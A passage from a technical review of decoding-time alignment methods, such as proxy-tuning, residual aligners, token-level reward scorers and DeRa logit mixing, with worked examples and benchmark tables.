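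Reasoning is a harder test because a solution can run to thousands of tokens. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-32B with the difference between a 1.5B reasoning model and the model it was trained from. The average score on six tests of maths, science and coding rose from 35.0 to 42.5, while the small reasoning model alone scored 33.1. A 32B model trained directly on the same kind of reasoning scored 60.2, so the combination closed about 30% of the gap between the unsteered and trained 32B models. *RAST* (2025) applies the same idea with a small model tuned by reinforcement learning. This raises the probability of words such as "instead" that mark a change of approach.

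Zhang and colleagues also trained the small reasoning model on 10,000 pairs in which only it or only the large model was right. This raised the average only to 43.5 and did not improve coding, probably because all the pairs came from maths.

One of their experiments comes close to adding a preference to an aligned model. The large model had already learned to reason, and the small "before" model had received the same kind of training, so the small "before" and "after" models differed only by a further round of reinforcement learning. Scores on two editions of AIME, a maths competition, rose from 45.8% to 47.5% and from 35.0% to 37.9%. Each edition has 30 problems, so each gain was less than one problem.

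Dividing by a small probability also causes errors. If the untuned small model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the tuned one gives it one in ten thousand, the formula multiplies the token's probability by 100, even if the change is noise. Mitchell and colleagues tried limiting the correction to tokens to which the tuned small model gave a high probability. The mildest limit reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter limits raised them to about 0.35.

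Each token needs one pass through the large model and two through small ones. This extra computation need not slow the reply, because the tuned small model usually predicts the same token as the combination. In speculative decoding, it drafts several tokens and the other models check them in a single pass. With Llama 2 on one set of questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The tuned 70B model alone generated 9.3 tokens per second.

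### The Residual Alignment Model

Liu, Liu and colleagues, whose claim about token-by-token products proved false, base their method on importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. The large model, called the proposal, supplies the samples, and the small model, called the residual aligner, supplies the weights. The ideal weight for a reply is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the large model.

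To train the aligner, they lower

**loss = −average log πA(target reply) + *c* · average log πA(large model's reply)**

The first term trains the aligner to give higher probability to the replies in the training data, and the second to give lower probability to what the large model would have written. The weight *c*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the second term. With preference pairs, the preferred reply is the target and the rejected reply replaces the large model's reply, so the large model does not have to run during training.

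Two features of this loss weaken its link to importance sampling. First, the exact loss contains the logarithm of an average, which Liu, Liu and colleagues replace with an average of logarithms. Their formula is therefore a lower bound on the exact loss, and reducing it does not guarantee that the exact loss falls. Second, they found that values of *c* from 0.00001 to 0.1 gave similar results on preference data. At the lowest values, the second term almost vanishes and the aligner is essentially a small model fine-tuned on good replies. It then estimates the target distribution rather than the ratio of the target to the large model. Proxy-tuning gets closer to a ratio by dividing by the untuned small model.

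To write each token, the program takes three steps:

1. **Propose.** It draws several candidate tokens from the large model, leaving out the least likely ones.
2. **Align.** It weights each candidate by the aligner's probability for it.
3. **Reduce.** It rescales the weights to add up to one and draws a single token from them.

Suppose the large model gives "or" 67%, "but" 24% and "and" 9%, and the aligner gives them 20%, 60% and 20%. Four draws from the large model might produce "or" three times and "but" once. Weighting each draw by the aligner's probability gives both words a total of 0.6, so each has a 50% chance. With many draws, the result approaches the normalized product of the two distributions, which gives "but" 49%. Liu, Liu and colleagues also describe a simpler implementation that masks every token outside the set of candidates. This would count "or" only once and give "but"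 75%, because the large model's probabilities would affect only which words become candidates.

An additional rule applies to aligners with fewer than seven billion parameters. If the aligner's KL divergence from the large model exceeds 0.1 at some token, the program ignores the aligner and draws that token from the large model. The rule protects the text from a poor small model, but it also removes the aligner's influence where the two models differ most. In the example the divergence is 0.52, so the program would ignore the aligner's shift from "or" towards a warning.

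In the main experiments, Liu, Liu and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B with a 1B aligner and Qwen2.5-14B with a 3B aligner. Before adding an aligner, they briefly trained each large model to handle the conversation format. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the output to a reference, after a correction for length. The tests were TL;DR, which asks for summaries of forum posts, and AlpacaEval 2, which contains general instructions.

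| Model and test | Large model | With aligner | Fully fine-tuned | Fully fine-tuned, with aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TL;DR | 65.72 | 70.19 | 70.09 | 71.80 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | 7.72 | 8.33 | 8.64 | 10.57 |
| Qwen, TL;DR | 59.76 | 61.87 | 66.89 | 71.56 |
| Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.45 | 15.41 | 17.50 | 17.86 |

On summaries, the 1B aligner improved Llama as much as fine-tuning all eight billion parameters did, although a fine-tuned 1B model scored only 39.32 alone. The summary test has only 300 examples, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. In the other three rows, the aligner fell short of full fine-tuning, most clearly on Qwen's summaries, where its gain was about 30% as large.

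For preferences, they used Anthropic-HH, another name for the HH-RLHF dataset from the Q-Adapter experiments. They trained each aligner once and attached it to two versions of the large model, one fine-tuned on the preferred replies and one trained further with DPO. GPT-4 again judged the results.

| Large model | Helpfulness | With aligner | Harmlessness | With aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 58.59 | 61.07 | 65.31 | 66.67 |
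| Llama 8B, DPO | 68.03 | 72.22 | 73.06 | 79.89 |
| Qwen 14B, fine-tuned | 61.50 | 64.83 | 60.99 | 67.89 |
| Qwen 14B, DPO | 74.53 | 75.39 | 71.41 | 74.76 |

The aligner helped in every case but did not replace DPO. It raised the fine-tuned Llama model's helpfulness by 2.5 points, while DPO raised it by 9.4. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. Adding the aligner to the DPO-trained Llama model improved harmlessness by 6.8 points with GPT-4 as the judge, but by only 0.8 with a Qwen model. DPO and the aligner were trained on the same dataset, so combining them strengthened an existing preference rather than adding a new one.

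### Sharing a vocabulary

All three designs combine the models' scores token by token, so both models need the same vocabulary, or list of tokens. If one model treats "password" as a single token and the other splits it into "pass" and "word", there is no matching pair of scores to add. This usually restricts the adapter to a small model from the same family, and even that may not be enough, since Liu, Liu and colleagues note that Llama 2 and Llama 3 have different vocabularies.

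Zhang and colleagues get round this by matching each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other. They build the mapping once, before generating any text. Using this mapping, their Qwen-based reasoning adapter improved the maths scores of large Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models, by up to 25.9 percentage points for EXAONE. This suggests that a rough match is good enough for some tasks, though spelling alone can't align the tokens when the two models split the text differently.

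A more thorough remedy is to combine the predictions byte by byte, as Chan and colleagues did with sequential Monte Carlo. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) uses byte-level combination to steer an untuned Llama 3.1 8B with the difference between two 1B OLMo models, one tuned and one untuned. The combination consistently beat both the Llama model and the tuned OLMo model.

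### Access to the large model

None of these designs needs the large model's weights, but they need more than the finished text that a chat service returns.

| Design | Needed from the large model in training | Needed at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Policy adapter | Probabilities, or sample replies for training a stand-in | Full distribution |
| Difference of two small models | Nothing | Full distribution |
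| Residual aligner | Sample replies, or nothing with preference pairs | A few sampled tokens, plus the full distribution for the KL rule |

A company that runs an open-weight model has access to its full logits. A customer of a hosted model may see only the few most likely tokens, and the adapter can then only reorder those. Some of the benefit is lost, because an adapter sometimes has to promote a token to which the large model gives a very low probability. In one of Liu, Han and colleagues' experiments, the small model had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer. With full access to the logits, more than 99.7% of the combined model's replies also included the hash signs before the answer.

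They also tested GPT-3.5 through a restricted interface, which returned log-probabilities for five tokens and could not continue a partly written reply. This limited them to one-token answers, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news. Adding the small model raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, but it had trained on articles retrieved for those same questions, which a real customer could not collect in advance.

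Some interfaces let users adjust token scores even if they reveal little about them. Zhang and colleagues mention an OpenAI setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. In principle, a program could send the adapter's scores through this setting, and the provider could add them to its own logits without disclosing those logits. The program would need a separate request for every token, and the service would have to continue the reply from where the last request stopped.

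## Adapters that score candidate tokens

An adapter can also be a scorer, a network that reads the reply so far plus one candidate token and returns a single number. The program adds that number to the candidate's log-probability:

**combined score(token) = log π1(token) + *b* · score(text so far + token)**

It then takes the token with the highest combined score, or samples one using softmax. This is the earlier formula with *w* = α̃, so the scorer weight *b* is 1/α̃.

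Scoring a whole vocabulary this way would take one run of the scorer per token, so the program usually scores only the *k* most likely tokens under the aligned model, where *k* is often between ten and forty. *SyRuP* (2026), a scorer for making models follow system prompts, also scores only plausible tokens, both to reduce the number of runs and to keep the model's output fluent.

How much computation scoring adds depends on the scorer's size relative to the language model's. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that scoring ten candidates with a small reward model adds 47% to the computation of Llama 2 7B, but 430% to that of the much smaller GPT-2 Large. But a scorer that outputs one number doesn't need to share the language model's vocabulary, because the program can convert each candidate to text and the scorer can tokenize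 it in its own way.

Published methods use nearly the same rule, but the number they add can be the reward for an unfinished reply, a prediction of the final reward, or one token's share of the final reward.

### Treating an unfinished reply as finished

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use an ordinary reward model as the scorer. Its training loss is the usual one for preference pairs:

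loss = −log σ( r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply) )

At each token, the program applies this reward model to the reply so far, as if the reply ended there. Anyone with a reward model can do this without further training.

The reward model's training loss involves only finished replies. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can minimise this loss and still give arbitrary scores to unfinished text. In their extreme case, every unfinished reply scores zero, so the reward model has no influence until the last token.

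The Wi-Fi reply shows how a misranking can arise. Suppose a reward model gives a reward of 1 to a reply that ends with a warning or suggests the library's Wi-Fi, and −1 to one that ends with a hacking app. After "You can ask your neighbour for the password, or", the aligned model suggests the hacking app 80% of the time and the library's Wi-Fi 20%. After "but" it always writes a warning, and after "and" it always writes something with a reward of 0.

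| Next token | Aligned model | Average reward once finished | Reward model's score now | Result with *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| or | 67% | −0.6 | 0.8 | 80% |
| but | 24% | 1 | 0.2 | 16% |
| and | 9% | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The reward model ranks every finished reply correctly but makes the worst opening more likely, and the training loss would not correct this. Perhaps the model learned that good replies often list options, and "or" looks like the start of a list.

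In practice, reward models carry some useful signal about unfinished text. With *b* set to 1.5 and ten candidate tokens, ARGS raised the average reward of a LLaMA 7B model's replies by about 20% over always taking the most likely token, and GPT-4 rated the ARGS replies at least as good in 64% of comparisons. But Khanov and colleagues measured the reward with the same model that had steered the replies. ARGS did less well in later tests, as the comparison with DPO below shows, although researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026.

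Rashid and colleagues repair the scorer by training it on beginnings of replies as well. For each length *i*, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( r(first *i* tokens of preferred) − r(first *i* tokens of rejected) )

A beginning then scores well if replies that start that way tend to win in the preference data. This score is sensible, but it depends on how replies in the data continue from that beginning, not on how the aligned model would continue it. The resulting token rule is also inexact. Rashid and colleagues show that it is proportional to a ratio of two different RLHF optima, one for texts of length *i* and one for texts a token shorter.

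On summaries of forum posts, the scorer reached an average reward of 2.36 under a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.41 for fine-tuning with PPO. On dialogue, it improved on ARGS by 0.09, which is well within the margin of error. GPT-4 preferred DPO's replies there in 59% of comparisons.

### Forecasting the final reward

The scorer can instead estimate the average reward the finished reply would get if the frozen model wrote the rest. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains such a scorer, V, which it calls a prefix scorer.

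They give two losses. For the simpler one, the frozen model writes complete replies, a reward model scores them, and training lowers

loss = ½ Σₜ [ V(first *t* tokens) − r(whole reply) ]²

The same beginning can lead to many endings, and the squared error is lowest when V equals their average reward. The other loss replaces the final reward with the scorer's own average prediction one token later:

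loss = ½ Σₜ [ V(first *t* tokens) − Σₐ π1(a) · V(first *t* tokens + a) ]²

The target becomes the actual reward only at the end of the reply. This version can be trained on replies that another model wrote. In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) also use squared errors, with targets that blend the final reward and later predictions. This blending is a standard technique called TD(λ).

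Mudgal and colleagues prove that adding *b* · V to the log-probabilities is optimal for a limited objective, which trades off the expected final reward against the KL divergence of the next token alone and assumes that the frozen model will write everything after that token. The same rule doesn't generally solve the KL-regularised problem for whole replies, although Han and colleagues state that it does, because the combined model will also write the rest of the reply and can avoid the bad endings.

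Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give the correct score, which is the residual Q-function for this choice of weights:

**exact score(text) = α̃ · log( average of exp(r2 / α̃) )**

The average runs over the frozen model's possible completions. The result is close to the ordinary average reward when α̃ is large, and approaches the reward of the best possible completion as α̃ shrinks. The ordinary average is therefore a good approximation only when steering is gentle. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead uses the small-α̃ limit, training a scorer to rate each beginning by its best completion.

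Here is the Wi-Fi example under both rules:

| Scorer weight *b* | Score | or | but | and |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average reward | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| 1 | Exact | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| 5 | Average reward | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | Exact | 36% | 64% | 0.2% |

At *b* = 5, both rules nearly always produce a reply worth 1 point. But the exact rule keeps the suggestion about the library, while the average rule drops "or" because the aligned model on its own followed it with hacking. The average rule's KL divergence from the aligned model is about 1.4, compared with 1.0 for the exact rule, with no improvement in score.

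The average rule can also lose reward. In a counterexample by Zhou and colleagues, one opening always leads to a reward of 0.1, while another leads to a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so with a high enough weight the rule always picks the first opening, even though steering after the second could have reached a reward of 1.

Their own method learns the distribution of final rewards from each point in the text and uses it to compute the exact score. For maths problems, that score is the probability of a correct answer. They compared the method with the average rule on two maths tests, using scorers with one billion parameters.

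| Frozen model and test | Accuracy alone | Average rule | Exact rule | KL, average rule | KL, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The exact rule improved accuracy only slightly over the average rule, but it moved the models less than half as far in all four rows. Zhou and colleagues also gathered training text with the combined model, so the formula may not fully explain these results. A one-billion-parameter scorer raised even Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH.

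The evidence for preferences is mixed. Mudgal and colleagues found that token-by-token control did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. Their scorers picked the reply that people preferred only 63% of the time, against 71% for the reward model used to train them. Results were much better when the program sampled several continuations, typically dozens of tokens long, kept the highest-scoring one and repeated the process. This also worked on a model already trained with DPO, without retraining the scorer. But the scorer and the DPO training targeted the same preference, so the test provides little evidence about adding a new one.

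Han and colleagues had more success scoring one token at a time. Their method's dialogue replies beat DPO's in 55% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. On summaries, their method roughly matched generating 128 candidates and keeping the best, with less than a sixth of the computation. Llama 2 7B guided by a one-billion-parameter scorer beat the unguided model 68% of the time, and a larger scorer did better.

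### Splitting the reward across tokens

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train the scorer so that its token scores add up to the reward of the whole reply. The scorer is a language model, π_r, and a token's score is its log-probability. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β_r · log π_r(preferred) − β_r · log π_r(rejected) )

where each log-probability is a sum over the reply's tokens. This is the DPO loss without a reference model. The combined model then multiplies π1 by a power of π_r at each token, as with the small language models in the previous section. One run of the scorer covers the entire vocabulary, but the two models have to share it.

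Xu and colleagues prove that scores of this form can represent any reward for whole replies, apart from a constant for each prompt. This doesn't make the token rule exact, because they derive the rule by replacing a product over whole replies with a product at each token, and the two-token counterexample rules out that step. Token scores that would make the rule exact do exist, but they depend on how the aligned model would continue, and GenARM's loss doesn't include the aligned model.

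GenARM did far better than ARGS in tests by Xu and colleagues. They compared each method with DPO on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, using a LLaMA 7B model and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method compared with DPO | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24% | 5% | 71% |
| GenARM | 48% | 7% | 45% |

A three-point lead on 300 prompts is too small to show that either method is better. GenARM also ran with half of DPO's entropy weight, so in theory its steering was twice as strong. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, about the same as ARGS. A method that drafted 20 more tokens for each of ten candidates before scoring them took 131 seconds.

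Xu and colleagues then used a 7B scorer to guide Tulu 2 models of up to 70B. This beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO training, without training the 70B model. They also report that ARGS often produced gibberish as replies grew longer. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend GenARM to handle several preferences at once.

### PAD: one scorer for many users

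Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, short for personalised alignment at decoding time, want a single scorer to serve users with different tastes. They write the reward of a token as a product of two lists of numbers:

reward = **w**ₚ · φ(text so far, token)

The list φ describes the token in its context, for example how expert or how brief it makes the reply. The list **w**ₚ depends only on the user's preference *p* and gives the value of each feature to that user. Suppose a token scores 0.5 for expertise and −0.2 for brevity. A user who cares only about expertise gives it 0.5, and one who cares only about brevity gives it −0.2. (The network learns its own features, which need not have such tidy names.)

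If one fixed model writes the text, the expected future reward separates in the same way, into **w**ₚ times the expected sum of future features, so a new preference needs only new weights. The separation is less clean for the best model, because the best model for a user who wants jokes produces different future features from the best model for a user who wants brevity. Chen and colleagues' formula for a new preference leaves those features unchanged.

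The scorer is Llama 3 8B with a LoRA module. Write π̂θ for its features as training changes them and π̂ref for their original values. Training lowers

loss = −log σ( **w**ₚ · [ β · log(π̂θ / π̂ref) for the preferred reply − the same for the rejected reply ] )

Chen and colleagues train in two stages. They first train the LoRA module to produce general features, holding the weights **w**ₚ fixed, which makes the loss work like DPO's. They then freeze the module and train a small output layer that turns a written preference into weights.

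A user states a preference in words, such as "expert and comprehensive", before the instruction. The output layer computes weights for that phrase, even if the preference never occurred in training. The training instructions also began with such phrases, so the part that computes the features apparently has access to the preference too, which would make the two halves less separate than they are in the formula.

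To support the claim that this generalises, Chen and colleagues prove that the loss on a new preference is small if that preference's weights are close to those of a familiar one. The theorem is about a procedure that keeps the best values for every familiar preference and picks the highest at each step, but PAD runs one scorer with the new preference's weights. The bound on the loss also grows with the length of the reply.

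During generation, the program adds β · **w**ₚ · log(π̂θ / π̂ref) to the aligned model's log-probability for each of the top ten tokens. This is exact only when the weights come from the first stage, β is 1, and the aligned model is the scorer's starting model. The starting model's probabilities then cancel, leaving the DPO-trained scorer. With any other aligned model, the scores reflect how the scorer would finish the reply, which is also the problem with using the difference between two small models.

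In the main tests, PAD steered a Llama 3 8B model whose only fine-tuning was supervised. The table shows results for one preference at a time on a set of general instructions. Three reward models supplied the rewards, and the win rates are against the unguided model, as judged by GPT-4. "Prompting" means only writing the preference into the prompt.

| Preference | Reward, unguided | Reward, PAD | Wins, PAD | Wins, prompting |
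|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.06 | 1.31 | 74% | 70% |
| Harmless | 0.83 | 1.03 | 92% | 90% |
| Humorous | −0.93 | 1.50 | 88% | 74% |
| Average | 0.32 | 1.28 | 84% | 78% |

PAD had the highest average of all the methods tested, including several that fine-tune the model. But humour accounts for about five-sixths of the rise in average reward. For helpfulness and harmlessness, PAD beat a plain prompt by only two to four points, so a company should try the prompt first.

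Chen and colleagues tested PAD on unseen preferences, using eight combinations of "expert", "informative", "creative" and their opposites. PAD had a higher win rate on all eight than either prompting or a model trained to rewrite replies. Some of these preferences were fairly close to the training data, which included ratings for complexity and verbosity.

The same scorer also guided models that were already aligned, which is closer to the company's problem. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average reward rose from 1.21 to 1.45, and GPT-4 preferred the guided replies 85% of the time. With Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-4 still preferred them 79% of the time, but the average reward fell from 0.97 to 0.96 because the humour score dropped. Guidance roughly doubled the time to generate the replies, from 120 to 256 seconds, and needed 17 gigabytes of extra memory.

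### Raising the scorer weight

Every learned scorer makes mistakes, and the scorer weight *b* multiplies them. If the scorer overrates a token by *e* points, the combined rule multiplies that token's odds by exp(*b* · *e*). Suppose the aligned model gives a garbled word a probability of 0.1% and the scorer overrates it by one point. The word then appears 0.3% of the time at *b* = 1, 13% at *b* = 5 and 96% at *b* = 10. Underrating a good word does less damage because there are usually other good words, so the errors don't cancel out. A high weight therefore favors the tokens that the scorer overrates most. Scoring only the top *k* tokens helps if the garbled word is not among them.

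More accurate scorers reduce the problem. Han and colleagues trained three scorers on different amounts of data. As the scorer's squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.811 and then 0.676, the reward of the guided replies rose from 0.287 to 0.355 and then 0.411.

In several experiments, quality rose with the weight and then fell. Khanov and colleagues saw this pattern in the average reward of ARGS, even though the same model steered the replies and measured their reward. The likely cause is therefore the scoring of unfinished text, and Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours short-term reward. In Zhou and colleagues' maths tests, a high weight on the average final reward reduced accuracy below that of the unguided model, while results with the exact score were much less sensitive to the weight. With PAD, raising β improved the scores at first, but past a certain point helpfulness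 and harmlessness declined.

Over-optimisation in the strict sense means that the score keeps rising while the text gets worse. *TESS 2* (2025) reports this in a diffusion language model, which refines a whole reply over many steps instead of writing it token by token. A guidance weight of 0.25 improved the model's AlpacaEval result by three points, but much higher weights produced replies that were mostly dashes, which the reward model still scored highly. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested one to five guidance steps with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Across these reward models, more steps raised the reward but eventually led to reward hacking. Both systems follow the reward model's gradient and are not restricted to a list of likely tokens, so a token scorer may fail less severely.

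Fine-tuning has the same weakness. When Han and colleagues optimised summaries for conciseness, PPO earned a higher reward than their scorer, but GPT-4 judged its summaries worse.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the true reward inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of methods that select among finished replies, such as keeping the best of *n*. It proposes stopping short of full optimisation and gives an algorithm to search for the best setting. The proof doesn't cover token-by-token scoring, but the practical advice carries over. The weight is best chosen using human ratings or another trusted measure, because the scorer's own scores may keep rising after the replies have stopped improving. The right weight also depends on the task. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs ARGS with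 a weight of 1.0 on HH-RLHF but 0.5 on tests of safety and general knowledge.

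## Changing the strength of a preference after training

A company may not know that a new preference is too strong or too weak until its users say so. It can change the weight on a scorer in seconds, but changing Q-Adapter's α0 requires retraining the adapter, because α0 is part of the training target. If a model has already learned the preference, the company can adjust its strength by running the versions from before and after that training and mixing their logits in whatever proportion the user picks.

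### Mixing instead of retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call this method decoding-time realignment, or DeRa. Developers normally find a good KL penalty by training a separate model at each candidate value. DeRa lets them try out the values on a single trained model. At each token, the program computes

**next-token distribution = softmax( (1 − λ) · reference model's logits + λ · aligned model's logits )**

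DeRa's λ is a mixing coefficient that sets the strength of a single learned reward relative to the KL penalty. It is not the λ in λr1 + r2, which weights one reward relative to another.

The formula comes from the closed-form solution. Training with an entropy weight of α1 gives πref(y) · exp(r1(y) / α1), rescaled to add up to one. Training again with a weight of α1/λ would give

πref(y) · exp( λ · r1(y) / α1 ), rescaled

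This exponential is the old one raised to the power λ, and the old one equals π1(y) / πref(y) up to a constant. Substituting that ratio removes the reward:

πref(y) · [ π1(y) / πref(y) ]^λ = πref(y)^(1−λ) · π1(y)^λ, rescaled

The reference model and one optimal aligned model are enough to work out the result of training at any other penalty. The two exponents add up to one, so the reference model's fluency keeps its normal weight and λ changes only the alignment.

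In the Wi-Fi example, the helpfulness scores were 0, 1 and 2, and α1 was 1. Different values of λ give these probabilities:

| λ | Equivalent penalty weight | Refuse | Hacking app | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, with the reward reversed | 78% | 17% | 4% |
| 0 | Infinite | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% |

When the mixing weight is between 0 and 1, the mixture interpolates between the two models, as if the developer had trained with a stronger penalty. When the weight is above 1, the mixture extrapolates, as if the penalty had been weaker. When the weight is below 0, the reward changes sign, and the mixture gives higher probability to the replies that training made less likely.

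The same algebra works for a new preference. If the company fine-tunes the aligned model on caution pairs, then uses the aligned model in place of the reference model, the mixture at the optimum is π1 · exp(λ · r2 / α̃). Changing λ therefore changes the weight on caution without affecting the original reward.

### Where the approximation enters

The derivation is exact for whole replies, but the program mixes the two models one token at a time. This makes no difference at λ = 0 or λ = 1, because the mixture is then one of the two models. At other values, the program again does not account for how the change will affect the rest of the reply.

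Suppose one opening always leads to a reply worth 1 point, while another leads to a reply worth 3 points 10% of the time and 0 points otherwise. The reference model uses each opening half the time, and α1 is 1. The aligned model then picks the second opening 52% of the time. A model retrained with half the penalty would pick it 85% of the time, because it would then write the 3-point reply 98% of the time. DeRa at λ = 2 also writes the 3-point reply 98% of the time after the second opening, but it picks that opening only 53% of the time. This is because it combines the first-token logits of the reference and aligned models, which reflect how those two models would continue, not how the mixture will.

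*DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. It also needs an approximation, because the exact mixture applies to the finished image but the program mixes at each step.

### Tests against retrained models

Liu, Guo and colleagues checked DeRa against models they trained at the other penalties. In a toy task, a small model earned a reward for summaries whose length fell in a set range. DeRa and the retrained models got similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. With both, the summaries got worse as the length reward rose.

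A more realistic test used a model trained to summarise Reddit posts with a penalty weight of 0.1. It varied λ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of DeRa and the retrained models generally agreed, even above λ = 1. Both showed that the original penalty had been too strong.

Liu, Guo and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the human-preferred summary in a pair a higher average log-probability per token. The results were less favourable to DeRa, which was close to the retrained models at small λ, but the gap grew as λ increased. Win rates can miss such differences because two models can write equally good summaries and still assign quite different probabilities.

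DeRa may therefore be most useful for finding a penalty to use in retraining. For Zephyr, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, a sweep of λ from 0 to 2 suggested that λ = 0.5 would reduce conversation quality only slightly. Liu, Guo and colleagues then retrained Zephyr at the matching penalty. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 7.37 to 7.23, while its accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 12.7% to 30.0%. The retrained model runs at normal speed, whereas DeRa doubles decoding time and memory. Averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits avoids this overhead, but it performed worse.

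### Going beyond the trained strength

Extrapolation magnifies every difference between the two models, including accidental ones. Suppose the reference model gives a garbled word a probability of one in a million and the aligned model gives it one in 10,000. If both models give the sensible words about the same probabilities, the garbled word appears about 1% of the time at λ = 2 and 50% of the time at λ = 3. Interpolation is much safer because each word's weight, before rescaling, lies between the two models' probabilities for that word.

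Liu, Guo and colleagues saw text break down at high values of λ. They asked Zephyr how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave instructions, at λ = 1 it warned against the idea, and at λ = 10 it still gave a warning but ran words together. In another test, PaLM 2 had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. Raising λ to 2 reduced the additions, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. The copying could be over-optimisation, which would also appear in a retrained model, while the stray characters look more like magnified noise. Retraining at those penalties would have separated the two causes, but they compared their results with retrained models only on the summarisation tasks and for Zephyr at λ = 0.5.

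There is some reason to expect moderate extrapolation to work. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the log-probabilities of most tokens changed almost linearly during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Extending these linear trends past the last checkpoint beat ordinary training by 4.2% on average in maths and coding, partly because continued training eventually made the models worse.

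Extrapolating the weights instead of the outputs can seriously degrade a model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) took the difference between the instruction-tuned and untuned weights of Gemma 3 12B, multiplied it by a factor greater than 1, and added it to the untuned weights. Accuracy and calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy) got steadily worse on every benchmark. A change in weights passes through many nonlinear layers, so the theory behind logit mixing doesn't cover it.

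### A layer that gives one model two outputs

DeRa has to keep two full models in memory. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, reduce this to one model and one extra layer. They copy the model's bottom layer and insert the copy below the original. They set the copy's output matrices to zero, so at first it passes its input through unchanged, and then train only this layer.

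To generate each token, the program sends the input through the model along two paths, one with the extra layer and one without it, and mixes the resulting logits with DeRa's formula. The output matches that of the original model at λ = 0 and that of the newly trained model at λ = 1.

For a model with seven billion parameters, the extra layer has 222 million. Training it with DPO took 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for LoRA and 3 hours 35 minutes for the full model. During generation, the two paths double the cache, as in Q-Adapter, and each token goes through nearly the whole network twice. Zhu and colleagues report slower generation but don't say by how much.

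The method was tested on four models, each first fine-tuned on conversations and then trained with DPO for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge.

| Model | Full DPO | Layer adapter, λ = 1 | Layer adapter, λ = 2 | DeRa, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.44 | 11.53 | 12.01 | 4.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.16 | 20.45 | 20.90 | 28.63 |
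| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.38 | 9.13 | 7.15 | 4.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.20 | 25.74 | 30.99 | 36.53 |

At λ = 1, the layer adapter matches full DPO. Extrapolating with DeRa greatly improved the two larger models and apparently made the two smaller ones worse. The result for one of the smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B, is doubtful because Zhu and colleagues report the same AlpacaEval scores for both (4.50 with the length correction and 4.97 without it), so one pair may be a copying error. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, DeRa raised the 3B model's win rate from 11.6 to 19.8.

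Zhu and colleagues' results also allow a comparison they don't make, between DeRa and retraining with a weaker penalty. The DPO version of Qwen2.5 7B used a penalty weight of 0.01, so DeRa at λ = 2 should behave like a model trained at 0.005. They trained such a model while testing other settings, and it scored 26.94, almost ten points below DeRa. On Arena-Hard it scored 46.7 against DeRa's 58.0. DeRa therefore did better than retraining here but did not closely match it, probably because DPO stopped well short of its optimum. Halving the penalty changes little in a short training run, whereas DeRa doubles the whole change that the run produced.

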